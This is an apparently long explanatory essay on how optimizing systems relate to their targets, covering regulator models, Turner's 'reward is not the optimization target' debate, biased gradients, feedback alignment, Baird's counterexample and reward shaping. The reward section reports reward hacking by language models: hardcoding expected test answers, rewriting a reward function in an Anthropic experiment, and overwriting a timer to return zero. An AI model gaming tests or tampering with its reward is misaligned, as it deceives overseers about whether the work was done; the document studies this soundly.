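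These beliefs must change as a careful reasoner's would. Suppose the thermostat is on and the sensor reads "middle". A reasoner who believed the temperature was from 20 to 23 and knew the heater would add 1 would expect 21 to 24. The reading rules out 24, leaving 21 to 23. The thermostat stays on, so its attributed belief is still 20 to 23. This range is wider than necessary but includes every remaining possibility, and the definition allows a regulator to forget information in this way. If the sensor instead reads "warm", the reasoner concludes that the temperature is exactly 24. The thermostat switches off, and its attributed belief becomes 21 to 24, which includes that value.

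The theorem holds because forward closure and consistent updating are the same condition. If R is forward-closed, any temperature the belief allows now must lead to one that the next belief allows. Since R lies inside G, the belief allows only good temperatures, so the thermostat always "believes" that it is succeeding.

The beliefs we attribute to the thermostat depend on the observer's choices as well as its wiring. If we choose a larger regulating set for the same good set, with temperatures from 19 to 24 when the heater is on and from 20 to 25 when it is off, the same device has different beliefs. The environment can also be imaginary. If the thermostat would keep a fish tank in the right range, we can interpret it as having beliefs about a fish tank that it has never heated.

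Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has a single internal state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. The thermostat's model is nearly as trivial, because its attributed beliefs alternate between two overlapping ranges. A detective is at the other extreme, with an internal state that changes with every clue as suspects are ruled out until one remains. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should start by building a model. Since every good regulator has a model in this sense, we can't infer how much information a system holds from the fact that it has one.

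### Goals that require a model

Richens and colleagues define a model so that an observer can't attribute one to an agent without evidence. They look for a procedure that takes only the agent's behaviour as input and returns the actual probabilities with which its environment changes. If such a procedure exists, the agent's policy must contain that information.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p. The agent fully observes the state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, such as "reach the kitchen, then the living room, then the charger", and into alternatives, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in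 its longest sequence.

An agent here is a policy that chooses each action based on a goal and the history so far. The agent can be suboptimal, but for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. This condition is a kind of regret bound, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's failure rate relative to the best policy.

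The procedure recovers a probability from the policy by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For either goal, the agent must go to state s, take action a, observe the next state and return to s, several times. One goal is met if the next state is s′ at most r times, and the other if it is s′ more than r times. The agent's choice of action shows which goal it is pursuing.

Suppose there are 10 repetitions and the true probability is 0.7. An optimal agent pursues "more than r" for every r up to 6, because more than six successes are likelier than six or fewer. At r = 7 it switches to "at most r". A switch at that point is possible only if p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More repetitions narrow this range, and an imperfect agent blurs the switch without hiding it. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the full set of probabilities, with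 errors no greater than

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event has probability 0.5, an optimal agent that can handle goals of depth 51 must contain an estimate of that probability accurate to within 0.1. The same bound holds at depth 101 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best policy, so greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the probability is 0.001, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent needn't have learned that the event is possible.

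Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour, which let the agents handle deeper goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which the average failure rate stayed within 4%. At every length of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's central assumption, but the procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error. This result is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

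The theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden parts. They also don't claim that the agent uses the recovered model to plan. The information is in its choices, perhaps in a form that no part of the agent uses as a model. A sceptic could add that the result depends largely on the goals chosen, because they amount to bets on how often something will happen, and an agent that bets well on every such question must have the frequencies in some form. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple either-or goals, and that other tasks would probably also work.

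### Why one fixed goal demands so much less

Suppose lever A opens a door with probability 0.9 and lever B with probability 0.2. If the only goal is to open the door with one pull, the best policy is to pull A. The same policy would be best if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, or any other pair in which A's is higher, so it shows which lever is better but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for goals that the agent must achieve at the next step. Even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy sets no useful limit on any single probability.

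That proof doesn't cover a fixed goal that takes many steps, but the same reasoning suggests why such a goal can require so little knowledge of the environment. The policy has to contain only the best action for each situation, and many different environments share the same best actions. Changing the goal changes which differences between environments affect the best action. With enough goals, the agent's choices are compatible only with environments that have nearly the same probabilities. Richens and colleagues compare this with inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour, where observers may need to see the agent in several environments to identify the goal.

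The thermostat has one good set, and one bit of memory is enough for it. *E. coli* can follow an attractant without being able to reach any chosen point in the water. Neither has to meet demands that would force it to contain a detailed model. A system with a single goal can still have one. Winning at chess is a single goal, and knowing a lot about how positions develop helps a player achieve it. Richens and colleagues note that researchers have recovered board positions from the internal activity of networks trained on games. In such cases the evidence for a model comes from examining the network, since having a single goal doesn't guarantee one.

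### Where the score is after training

The policy described earlier, which chose between A (reward 1) and B (reward 0), consists of a single number, θ. If training stops with θ at 5, the policy chooses A with probability 0.993. If someone then swaps the two rewards, the policy still chooses A, because nothing in it refers to either reward. If someone resets θ to 0, it stays there and the policy chooses at random. If training were switched back on with the original rewards, θ would climb again. By Flint's test, the system that optimizes reward is the policy together with the training program and the source of the reward.

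A large network that has finished training may also steer its surroundings towards some target. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this target usually won't be reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. When the reward arrives, the active computations are those that recognise trash, pick it up and carry it. The update makes this behaviour more likely in similar situations, but it doesn't automatically create an interest in the button. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates. By then its decisions favour putting trash away, and it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and neglect the trash.

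Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim for reward, because training selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, then we can't tell from the training record whether the agent is aiming for reward, the goal or red objects. He also points out that evolution selected animals for the number of descendants they left, yet people don't generally organise their lives around that number.

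Some learning methods provably end with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner thinks these proofs have little bearing on realistic agents, because they require the agent to try every possible action. An agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

In November 2022, he withdrew the claim that reward always strengthens the computations that preceded it. He added a note in 2023 limiting the argument to policy-gradient methods without an explicit model of the environment, such as REINFORCE.

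### Replies to Turner

In the first long reply beneath Turner's post, the commenter grants that trained policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything, but argues that gradient descent favours whatever earns more reward. In a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task. This difference arises during ordinary training because real reward signals are imperfect. Suppose that in 5% of episodes the grader rewards something other than the completed task. A policy that always completes the task then earns 0.95 on average, while one that predicts the grader correctly earns 1. There is therefore a reward gradient from the first policy to the second, even if no one leaves a reward button within reach.

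Turner answered that his claim mostly concerns exploration, because an agent that never tries a behaviour gets no update towards it. This answer doesn't apply if the policy already takes the grader into account, even rarely, because training can then strengthen that behaviour. But this doesn't determine what the policy ends up valuing. A policy can learn to predict its grader in order to get its work accepted, just as a student can study an examiner's habits without caring about marks for their own sake.

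Another reply concerns systems that plan. A program that predicts the reward of each possible course of action and chooses the one with the highest prediction has a built-in representation of reward, much as a chess program has a built-in scoring rule. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question written in response to Turner, reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement is partly about which systems matter. Turner's argument is strongest for a policy that neither receives reward as input nor predicts it, and weakest for a planner designed to maximize predicted reward. Even a planner usually relies on learned estimates of value, which can differ from the actual reward.

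### What language models reveal about reward

Language models have read about reward before training on reward begins, as Turner acknowledges in a later post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. This complicates his 2022 assumption that an agent would acquire other aims before it could think about reward. A language model already has the concept, so if it ever reasons about how to get reward, training can reinforce that reasoning. It may also have absorbed the stereotype that clever AI systems seek reward, and come to apply it to itself. He therefore considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects that ordinary training won't produce it.

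The post is mainly about "reward hacking", which covers two kinds of behaviour. In the first, a model satisfies its task specification in an unintended way, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. In the second, it pursues the reward signal itself, for example by altering the code that computes it. Turner reports that almost all the reward hacking people had observed was of the first kind, and that he often saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, cut corners in this way.

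Turner's evidence on reward tampering comes from an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, designed to lead a model by stages towards rewriting its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is strong evidence against a general drive to tamper in that model, but weaker evidence about whether reward was its goal, because a model can choose every action to get reward without ever changing the code that computes it.

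The boundary between the two kinds of behaviour is not always clear. A commenter on the same post recalls an AI system that had to minimize the time taken to compute a function, and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The timer was the measuring instrument, so this looks more like tampering than an unintended solution. The system had enough information to find and alter the timer, but the example doesn't show whether it would have cared about the reward without a task.

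A model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either. Turner notes that if a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating texts in which AI systems talk like that. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or value it for its own sake. All of these could produce the same sentence and the same action.

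This evidence makes it plausible that language models represent the general concept of reward, and some of them can clearly use information about the tests they face. It doesn't establish that a finished model represents its own grader from training, much less that such a representation directs its choices. To find out, researchers would have to look for that representation inside the network, as they have done for board positions, and check whether changing it changes what the model does.

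Turner proposes a behavioural test for the stronger claim that a model values reward itself. The model would have to choose reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal. This preference would have to arise from ordinary training on reward, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it. A stricter version would repeat the test on a model that had never been trained on text about AI, since only then could we attribute the preference to the reward training rather than to stories about AI.

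## How closely must the internal gradient match the true one?

*E. coli* climbs towards an attractant even though it loses nearly all the information that reaches its surface, so a system can reach an optimum without knowing the gradient exactly. To find out how wrong the direction can be, we can keep the objective fixed and correct, and vary only the direction of the steps. The calculation is simplest for a loss, which each step should lower.

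### Why 90 degrees is the limit

Let g be the true gradient of the loss and d the direction a system uses in its place. Each step goes from x to x − γd, where γ is the step size. If the loss had a constant slope, it would fall by γ(g · d). The dot product g · d is the sum of the products of the matching entries of g and d. It also equals the length of g times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them.

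Real landscapes curve, so this prediction is slightly off. If the curvature is never more than L in any direction, the loss can exceed the prediction by at most half of L times the squared length of the step:

new loss ≤ old loss − γ(g · d) + ½Lγ²|d|².

*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) bases its analysis on this smoothness inequality. Halving γ halves the gain in the middle term but quarters the last term, so if g · d is positive, the gain outweighs the last term once the step is small enough. The dot product is positive whenever the angle between d and g is less than 90 degrees. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, a small step raises the loss.

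A direction can be within the limit and still be very inefficient. Suppose g and d both have length 1 and L is 1. At an angle φ, the inequality guarantees a gain of γ cos φ − γ²/2. This guaranteed gain is largest when γ = cos φ, where it equals ½cos²φ.

| Angle from the true gradient | Best step size | Gain per step | Share of the exact gradient's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.25 | 50% |
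| 60° | 0.5 | 0.125 | 25% |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.015 | 3% |
| 89° | 0.017 | 0.00015 | 0.03% |

In a round bowl, where the curvature is 1 in every direction, these gains are exact. The true gradient leads to the bottom in one step. If the direction is 80 degrees off, each step removes 3% of the remaining loss, so removing 99% of the initial loss takes about 150 steps. The step size also matters more, because any step larger than 0.35 now increases the loss.

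The angle between the internal and true gradients is a poorer guide in a long, narrow valley. Take the loss (x² + 100y²)/2, which has its optimum at the origin, and start at the point x = 10, y = 1. The true gradient there is (10, 100), which points almost straight across the valley. A system whose internal gradient was (10, 1) would be off by 79 degrees, yet descending along it would lead straight to the optimum.

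### Random errors and constant errors

Ajalloeian and Stich split the error in an estimated gradient into noise, which averages to zero, and bias, which remains after averaging.

Suppose the loss is x²/2, whose slope at x is x, and each reading of the slope is wrong by +1 or −1 at random. With a constant step size of 0.1, x keeps wandering around the optimum at a typical distance of 0.23. A step size of 0.01 reduces that distance to 0.07 but makes the approach about ten times slower. If the step sizes are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, then after t steps x is minus the average of the t errors. After 10,000 steps the typical distance is 0.01, and it keeps shrinking.

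Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published the standard conditions for such step sizes in 1951. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the system can cover any distance. Their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the accumulated noise dies away. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on meets both conditions, while a constant step size fails the second.

Taking smaller steps doesn't remove bias. If the true slope is x and every reading is 0.1 too high, the system follows x + 0.1. That reading is zero at x = −0.1, so the system stops there, 0.1 from the optimum. Between −0.1 and 0, the true slope is negative but the reading is positive, so each step goes the wrong way. With only one adjustable quantity, a direction is either right or exactly opposite, so the 90-degree condition fails only in this stretch.

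The general result covers noise and bias together, for any smooth loss. Suppose the noise has a mean squared length of at most σ², and the squared length of the bias is at most m|g|² + ζ², where m is less than 1. The first part of the bias shrinks as the gradient shrinks, while the second part, ζ², need not. Let F be the amount by which the starting loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. For any step size up to 1/L, the average squared length of the true gradient over T steps is then at most

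2F / (γT(1 − m)) + γLσ² / (1 − m) + ζ² / (1 − m).

More steps shrink the first term and smaller steps shrink the second, but neither affects the third. In the example with a slope error of 0.1, m is 0 and ζ² is 0.01. The true slope at the stopping point is −0.1, whose square is also 0.01, so the bound is exact.

If ζ is zero, the third term disappears and the gradient can still shrink to zero, even with a large bias. With m = 0.81, the bias can be 90% as long as the gradient and turn the average direction by up to 64 degrees, though the bound becomes about five times looser. Ajalloeian and Stich point out that this contradicts a common belief that stochastic gradient descent converges only with unbiased estimates. However, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which may be a poor local optimum.

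The damage from a constant bias depends on how steep the landscape is. On the flatter loss x²/200, whose slope is x/100, the same error of 0.1 moves the stopping point from 0 to −10. Ajalloeian and Stich also describe a loss with a rounded bottom and straight sides of slope 1. If the error subtracts 2 from every reading, a system that starts to the right of the rounded part always reads −1 and moves away from the optimum forever.

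Later theorems relax the assumptions, but constant bias still sets a floor on their error bounds. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) covers a wider range of biased estimates, and its bound contains a bias term that remains however long training lasts. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) extends the guarantees to Adagrad and RMSProp, two training methods that adjust their step sizes using past gradients.

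### A network that learns from random feedback

Backpropagation gives each hidden unit (one between the input and the output) its own error signal. To calculate it, the training program multiplies each output error by the weight that connects the hidden unit to that output. A brain would have trouble doing this, because the neurons that carry errors back would need information about the strengths of all the forward connections.

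Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced those backward weights with fixed random numbers, a method they call feedback alignment. Backpropagation sends back Wᵀe, where W is the table of forward weights from the hidden units to the outputs, Wᵀ is the same table used in reverse, and e is the list of output errors. Feedback alignment sends back Be, where B is the table of random feedback weights. By the 90-degree condition, Be is useful if its dot product with Wᵀe is positive on average.

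In a small linear network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs, the angle between the internal gradient and the true one started at about 90 degrees. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* explains that this happens because any two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. The angle soon shrank during training. It never reached zero, but the loss fell as quickly as it did with backpropagation.

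Lillicrap and colleagues then trained a network with 1,000 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. It misclassified 2.1% of the test images on average over 20 runs, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. They had chosen the learning settings to suit backpropagation, so the comparison didn't favour their own method. When they deleted half of the forward and feedback weights at random, the error was still only 2.4%.

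Because the feedback weights are fixed, only the forward weights can change to bring the two signals into line. *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2014) explains the mechanism using a network with one neuron per layer. Suppose the input and the correct output are both 1. The first weight is u and the second is w, so the output is uw and the error is e = 1 − uw. Backpropagation changes u in proportion to w·e. Feedback alignment, with the feedback weight fixed at 1, changes u in proportion to e. Both methods change w in proportion to u·e.

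Training starts with u = 0 and w = −0.5. Backpropagation would lower u, but feedback alignment raises it, and the error grows from 1 to about 1.19. Once u is positive, the rule for the second weight raises w. When u reaches 1, w passes zero, and from then on it has the same sign as the fixed feedback weight, so the feedback changes u in the right direction. The error falls to zero with u at about 1.52 and w at about 0.66.

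In the larger networks, the feedback weights similarly influence the first layer's weights, which in turn influence how W develops. The match isn't guaranteed from every starting point, since even the three-neuron network has a small region of starting weights from which w stays negative. Starting near zero avoids this region.

The angle that remains at the end needn't be a defect. Lillicrap and colleagues found that if the weights start small, W comes to act like a local pseudoinverse (an approximate inverse) of B. The feedback then resembles the Gauss-Newton method, which corrects for uneven curvature like that of the narrow valley. But this analysis doesn't fully explain why feedback alignment works.

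Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sent the output error through random weights directly to every hidden layer. In fully connected networks, this method did almost as well as backpropagation on test images of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. It could also reduce the training error of very deep networks to zero, though that is a weaker result than a low test error.

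The original feedback alignment method works less well as layers are added. *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022) reports that it learned poorly in a five-layer network, even on handwritten digits, and coped less well with small amounts of data. This is probably because the error passes back through a table of random weights at each layer, and the forward weights must align with each table before the earliest layers receive a useful signal. Backpropagation remains the standard way to train large networks, including language models. The success of feedback alignment in small networks shows that a system can learn without an exact gradient, but not that random feedback is practical at a larger scale.

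### A prediction that chases itself

Some learning rules look like gradient descent but can lead away from the target indefinitely. Temporal-difference learning, for example, estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward a policy can expect from there on, with future rewards reduced by a discount factor for each step of delay. The rule moves the estimate for the current state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The system therefore learns partly from its own predictions, which is called bootstrapping.

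In 1995 Baird constructed a small example in which this goes wrong. A common version has seven states and two actions. One action leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. The system has to evaluate a policy that always takes the action leading to the seventh state, but the policy that collects its data takes that action only one time in seven. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero.

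The system estimates the state values using eight weights. *Gradient Descent Temporal Difference-difference Learning* (2022) gives the estimate as 2wⱼ + w₈ for each state j from 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₈ for state 7. Setting every weight to zero gives the correct values, so the system can represent them. The weights usually start at 1, except for w₇, which starts at 10.

The first six estimates then start at 3 and the seventh at 12. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rule moves every estimate towards a target of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The first six are 8.88 below this target, and the seventh is 0.12 above it. All seven estimates share w₈, so the six large corrections raise it strongly, and w₈ counts twice in the seventh estimate. After one average update for every state with a step size of 0.01, the first six estimates have risen to 3.89 and the seventh to 13.06. The target has therefore risen more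 than the first six estimates have. After 100 such rounds, the seventh estimate is about 295.

All seven estimates already move away from their true value of zero in the first round, so the update points more than 90 degrees from the direction that would reduce the error. With smaller steps, the error still grows, but more slowly.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the instability to what Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad: bootstrapping, estimating values from shared weights, and learning from data that a different policy collected. Any two of these are safe together, according to the survey, but Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, note an exception. Temporal-difference learning from the policy's own data, which combines only the first two, converges when the estimates are linear in the weights, as Baird's are, but can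 diverge when they aren't, as in a neural network. The linear case shows that a system can converge reliably without following a gradient, since the temporal-difference update generally isn't the gradient of any function.

Baird proposed following the true gradient of the mismatch between successive estimates, including the part that comes through the target. This converges, but possibly to a different answer. Later methods add corrections to the original rule. In 100 trials on Baird's example, *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) found that one such method, TDC, brought the error below 0.01 after 100,000 steps, while the ordinary rule diverged. The deep Q-network (DQN) combines all three ingredients of the triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes DQN's success to two devices that made learning stable enough in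 practice: a store of past experience to train on, and a separate copy of the network that supplies the targets and changes more slowly.

### An update that is no function's gradient

The discount factor causes a different problem for methods that follow the policy gradient. To maximise the discounted reward, a system should discount the rewards that follow each action and also give less weight to what it learns from later actions, because those actions contribute less to the total. Most programs only discount the rewards. Nota and Thomas examined eight popular algorithms and found that all of them left out the second discount, and that only one of the eight papers introducing them pointed this out.

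Is the resulting update at least the gradient of some other objective? Nota and Thomas proved that it need not be. In their example, a policy has to choose the right action in a first state, and then again in a second, to earn a reward of 1. One quantity, θ₁, controls the first choice, and another, θ₂, controls the second. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the right choices, and s₁ and s₂ are their slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, then the update is

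(γs₁p₂, p₁s₂),

where γ now stands for the discount factor. In any smooth landscape, the rate at which the first slope changes with θ₂ must equal the rate at which the second slope changes with θ₁. Here the two rates are γs₁s₂ and s₁s₂. They differ whenever γ is less than 1, so no landscape has these slopes.

In this example the flaw does little harm. The true gradient, (γs₁p₂, γp₁s₂), has the same signs as the update, so the two are always within 90 degrees of each other. With γ = 0.5 and both probabilities at one half, the angle is only 18 degrees.

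Nota and Thomas's other example is much worse. A policy has a single adjustable quantity, so it chooses action A over action B with the same probability p in every state. Always choosing A earns rewards of 1, −2 and 100, while always choosing B earns −1, 2 and −100. The discount factor is 0, so the stated objective counts only the first reward, and its slope is 2p(1 − p). But the program also gives full weight to the second state, where the slope of the immediate reward is −4p(1 − p). The slopes add up to −2p(1 − p), which has the wrong sign everywhere. The policy therefore ends up always choosing B, the worst possible result with or without discounting. Nota and Thomas chose a discount factor of 0 for simplicity, but similar cases exist at 0.99 if the task is long enough.

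An October 2026 revision of the paper spells out the limits of the proof. The eight algorithms differ in other ways, so the result doesn't automatically apply to each of them. The update can also be a true gradient in some tasks, such as those with one-step episodes, and the problem disappears when the discount factor is 1. Programs that omit the second discount have worked well in practice, and Nota and Thomas say the reason is still unknown.

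### How good are the gradients used in practice?

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured the gap in networks learning to control simulated robots. They estimated the true gradient from ten million pairs of situations and actions, and compared it with estimates from about 2,000 pairs, the usual number at the time. The cosine between them was low, and sometimes zero or negative. The match got worse as training went on and was worst for a humanoid robot, the hardest task, but the policies kept improving.

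Individual gradient estimates can have a low cosine with the true gradient even when they are unbiased, if they are noisy enough, as *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) explains. However, Ilyas and colleagues found signs of bias in PPO (proximal policy optimization), one of the two algorithms they tested. PPO climbs a substitute objective, which it recalculates as it goes. Even with far more samples than usual, its steps often lowered the true reward.

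These measurements are from 2018 and concern small networks. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, studied the same question with methods now common for language models, and separated noise from bias. They approximate the expected cosine between an estimate and the true gradient as

c / √(1 + ν/B),

where B is the number of attempts in a batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the cosine that would remain if the noise averaged out completely. A larger batch reduces the effect of ν, but the cosine can't rise above c.

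They compared PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict reward. This reduces noise, but if the method also bootstraps from the critic's predictions, errors in those predictions introduce bias. GRPO has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

As an invented example, suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 10,000. With 100 attempts, PPO's expected cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.10, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. The two cosines are equal at 17,500 attempts, and at 100,000 GRPO's is 0.95 and PPO's is 0.80.

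The results of more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, broadly fit this pattern. On mathematics problems, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic once batches reached about 1,000 attempts, but it only matched the versions that relied on the critic less. On longer computer tasks, the two methods performed equally well at about 2,000 attempts, the largest batch tested, though each setting had only one training run. In a simulated running task with 200 actions per episode, two of the three versions of PPO still outperformed GRPO at 65,536 attempts. Wei and colleagues caution that the formula applies most directly to the simulated control tasks, because language-model training involves further adjustments that weaken the link between cosine and progress. Their critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer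 to a mathematics problem, so ordinary critics might do less well.

GRPO can have its own bias because its standard form divides each reward difference by the spread of rewards in the group. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, this rescales the ideal gradient for a single question without changing its direction. But the scale depends on how often the policy succeeds. In large groups, it's about 2 for a question the policy gets right half the time and about 10 for one it gets right 99% of the time. If the ideal gradient raises a weight by 2 for the first question and lowers it by 1 for the second, the ideal sum is +1, but the rescaled sum is 4 − 10 = −6. Leaving out the division avoids this, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that the resulting estimate is proportional to an unbiased one.

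### What the signal has to get right

The average signal must be zero at the optimum, where the true gradient is zero. Otherwise the system stops somewhere else or doesn't stop at all. Around the optimum, the angle between the signal and the true gradient must also stay below 90 degrees by some margin, and the closer it is to 90 degrees, the smaller the steps must be.

In the round bowl, a signal as long as the gradient but always 80 degrees to one side of it meets both requirements, and the system spirals in to the bottom if the step size is below 0.35. A signal equal to the gradient plus a constant error of 0.1 fails the first requirement. It leaves the system 0.1 from the bottom, even though it points almost exactly the right way when the system is far away. Further out, the signal can be wrong for a while if something corrects it in time, as the forward weight did in the network with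 three neurons.

A system can meet both requirements without its internal state resembling its target. In the digit experiment, the random feedback weights contained no information about digits, yet the network learned to read digits. However, even a system that follows the exact gradient can end up on the lower peak, as in the two-peak landscape.

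## What must the internal score share with the real target?

A system can follow the slope of its internal score exactly, with none of the estimation errors discussed above, and still miss the real target if that score differs from what its designers want. A robot's program may add up rewards for progress when the designers want it to reach its destination. A language model may be trained to maximize another network's ratings when the designers want answers that people would prefer. For the system to reach the real target, its internal score must meet two independent requirements: the optimum must be in the right place, and the score must slope towards that place from where the system starts.

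### The same peak with a flatter path

Suppose the real target is S = −(x − 3)², the hill that the jittering unit climbed, but the system climbs E = e^S, where e is about 2.718. Since e^S rises whenever S rises, both scores rank all settings in the same order and peak at x = 3. But the slope of E is the slope of S multiplied by e^S. At x = 0, S is −9 and e^S is about 0.00012, so the slope of S is 6 while the slope of E is only about 0.00074.

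With a step size of 0.1, a system that starts at x = 0 and climbs S comes within 0.1 of the peak in 16 steps. A system that climbs E needs about 2,600 steps from the same start, and about 1.5 million if it starts at x = −1. A larger step size doesn't fix this, because the flattening is uneven. A step size that moves the system 0.6 units at x = 0 would move it almost 700 units at the steepest part of E, which is close to the peak.

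The score −(x − 5)² fails in the opposite way. It is steep at x = 0, so the system moves quickly to 5. The real score rises from −9 to nearly 0 as the system nears 3, then falls to −4 at 5.

### Paying for progress

If only a completed task earns a reward, the score is flat across policies that never complete it, because they all earn the same. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way.

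Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces this problem to a row of four places with a goal beyond the last. Each move along the row earns −1 and the final move to the goal earns 100, so the direct route earns 97. If each move along the row towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. If future rewards aren't discounted, the agent can always earn more by making another round trip before going to the goal, so it never reaches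 the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards safely. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example there is no discounting, so γ is 1. The four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now costs 4, so a round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before shaping. The direct route earns 106, which is 9 more than before, and every other route from the first place to the goal also gains exactly 9.

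To see why this works in general, add up the discounted extra rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is 1 and the path is a loop, the sum is zero because the first and last states are the same. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as the path continues, leaving −Φ(s₀). If γ is 1 and the task eventually ends, we can set the final state's potential to zero, which also leaves −Φ(s₀).

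Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the same policies remain best and nearly best. For the bicycle, the designer could use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. With no discounting, the agent would earn a bonus for every metre it moved closer to the goal and lose the same amount for every metre it moved away, so riding in a full circle would earn nothing extra.

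Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of extra reward guarantees that the best policy stays the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

The potential also gives the agent a slope to follow where the original reward is flat. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each move earns −1 and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the total reward on the way there. A move that brings the agent one square closer raises the potential by 1.25 and so earns 0.25 in total, while a move one square away earns −2.25. Without shaping, both moves earn −1, so the agent can't tell which is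 better until it has found the goal.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Klassen notes that with this potential, the best achievable value is zero everywhere. The best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and any worse action has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would have little need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can still help.

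Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* examines learners that store an estimated value for each action in each state. It shows that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates are based on the potential, so shaping amounts to a better starting point. The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't ensure that a particular learner finds it. For example, a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal also rewards steps into a dead end beside it.

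### When the score is learned

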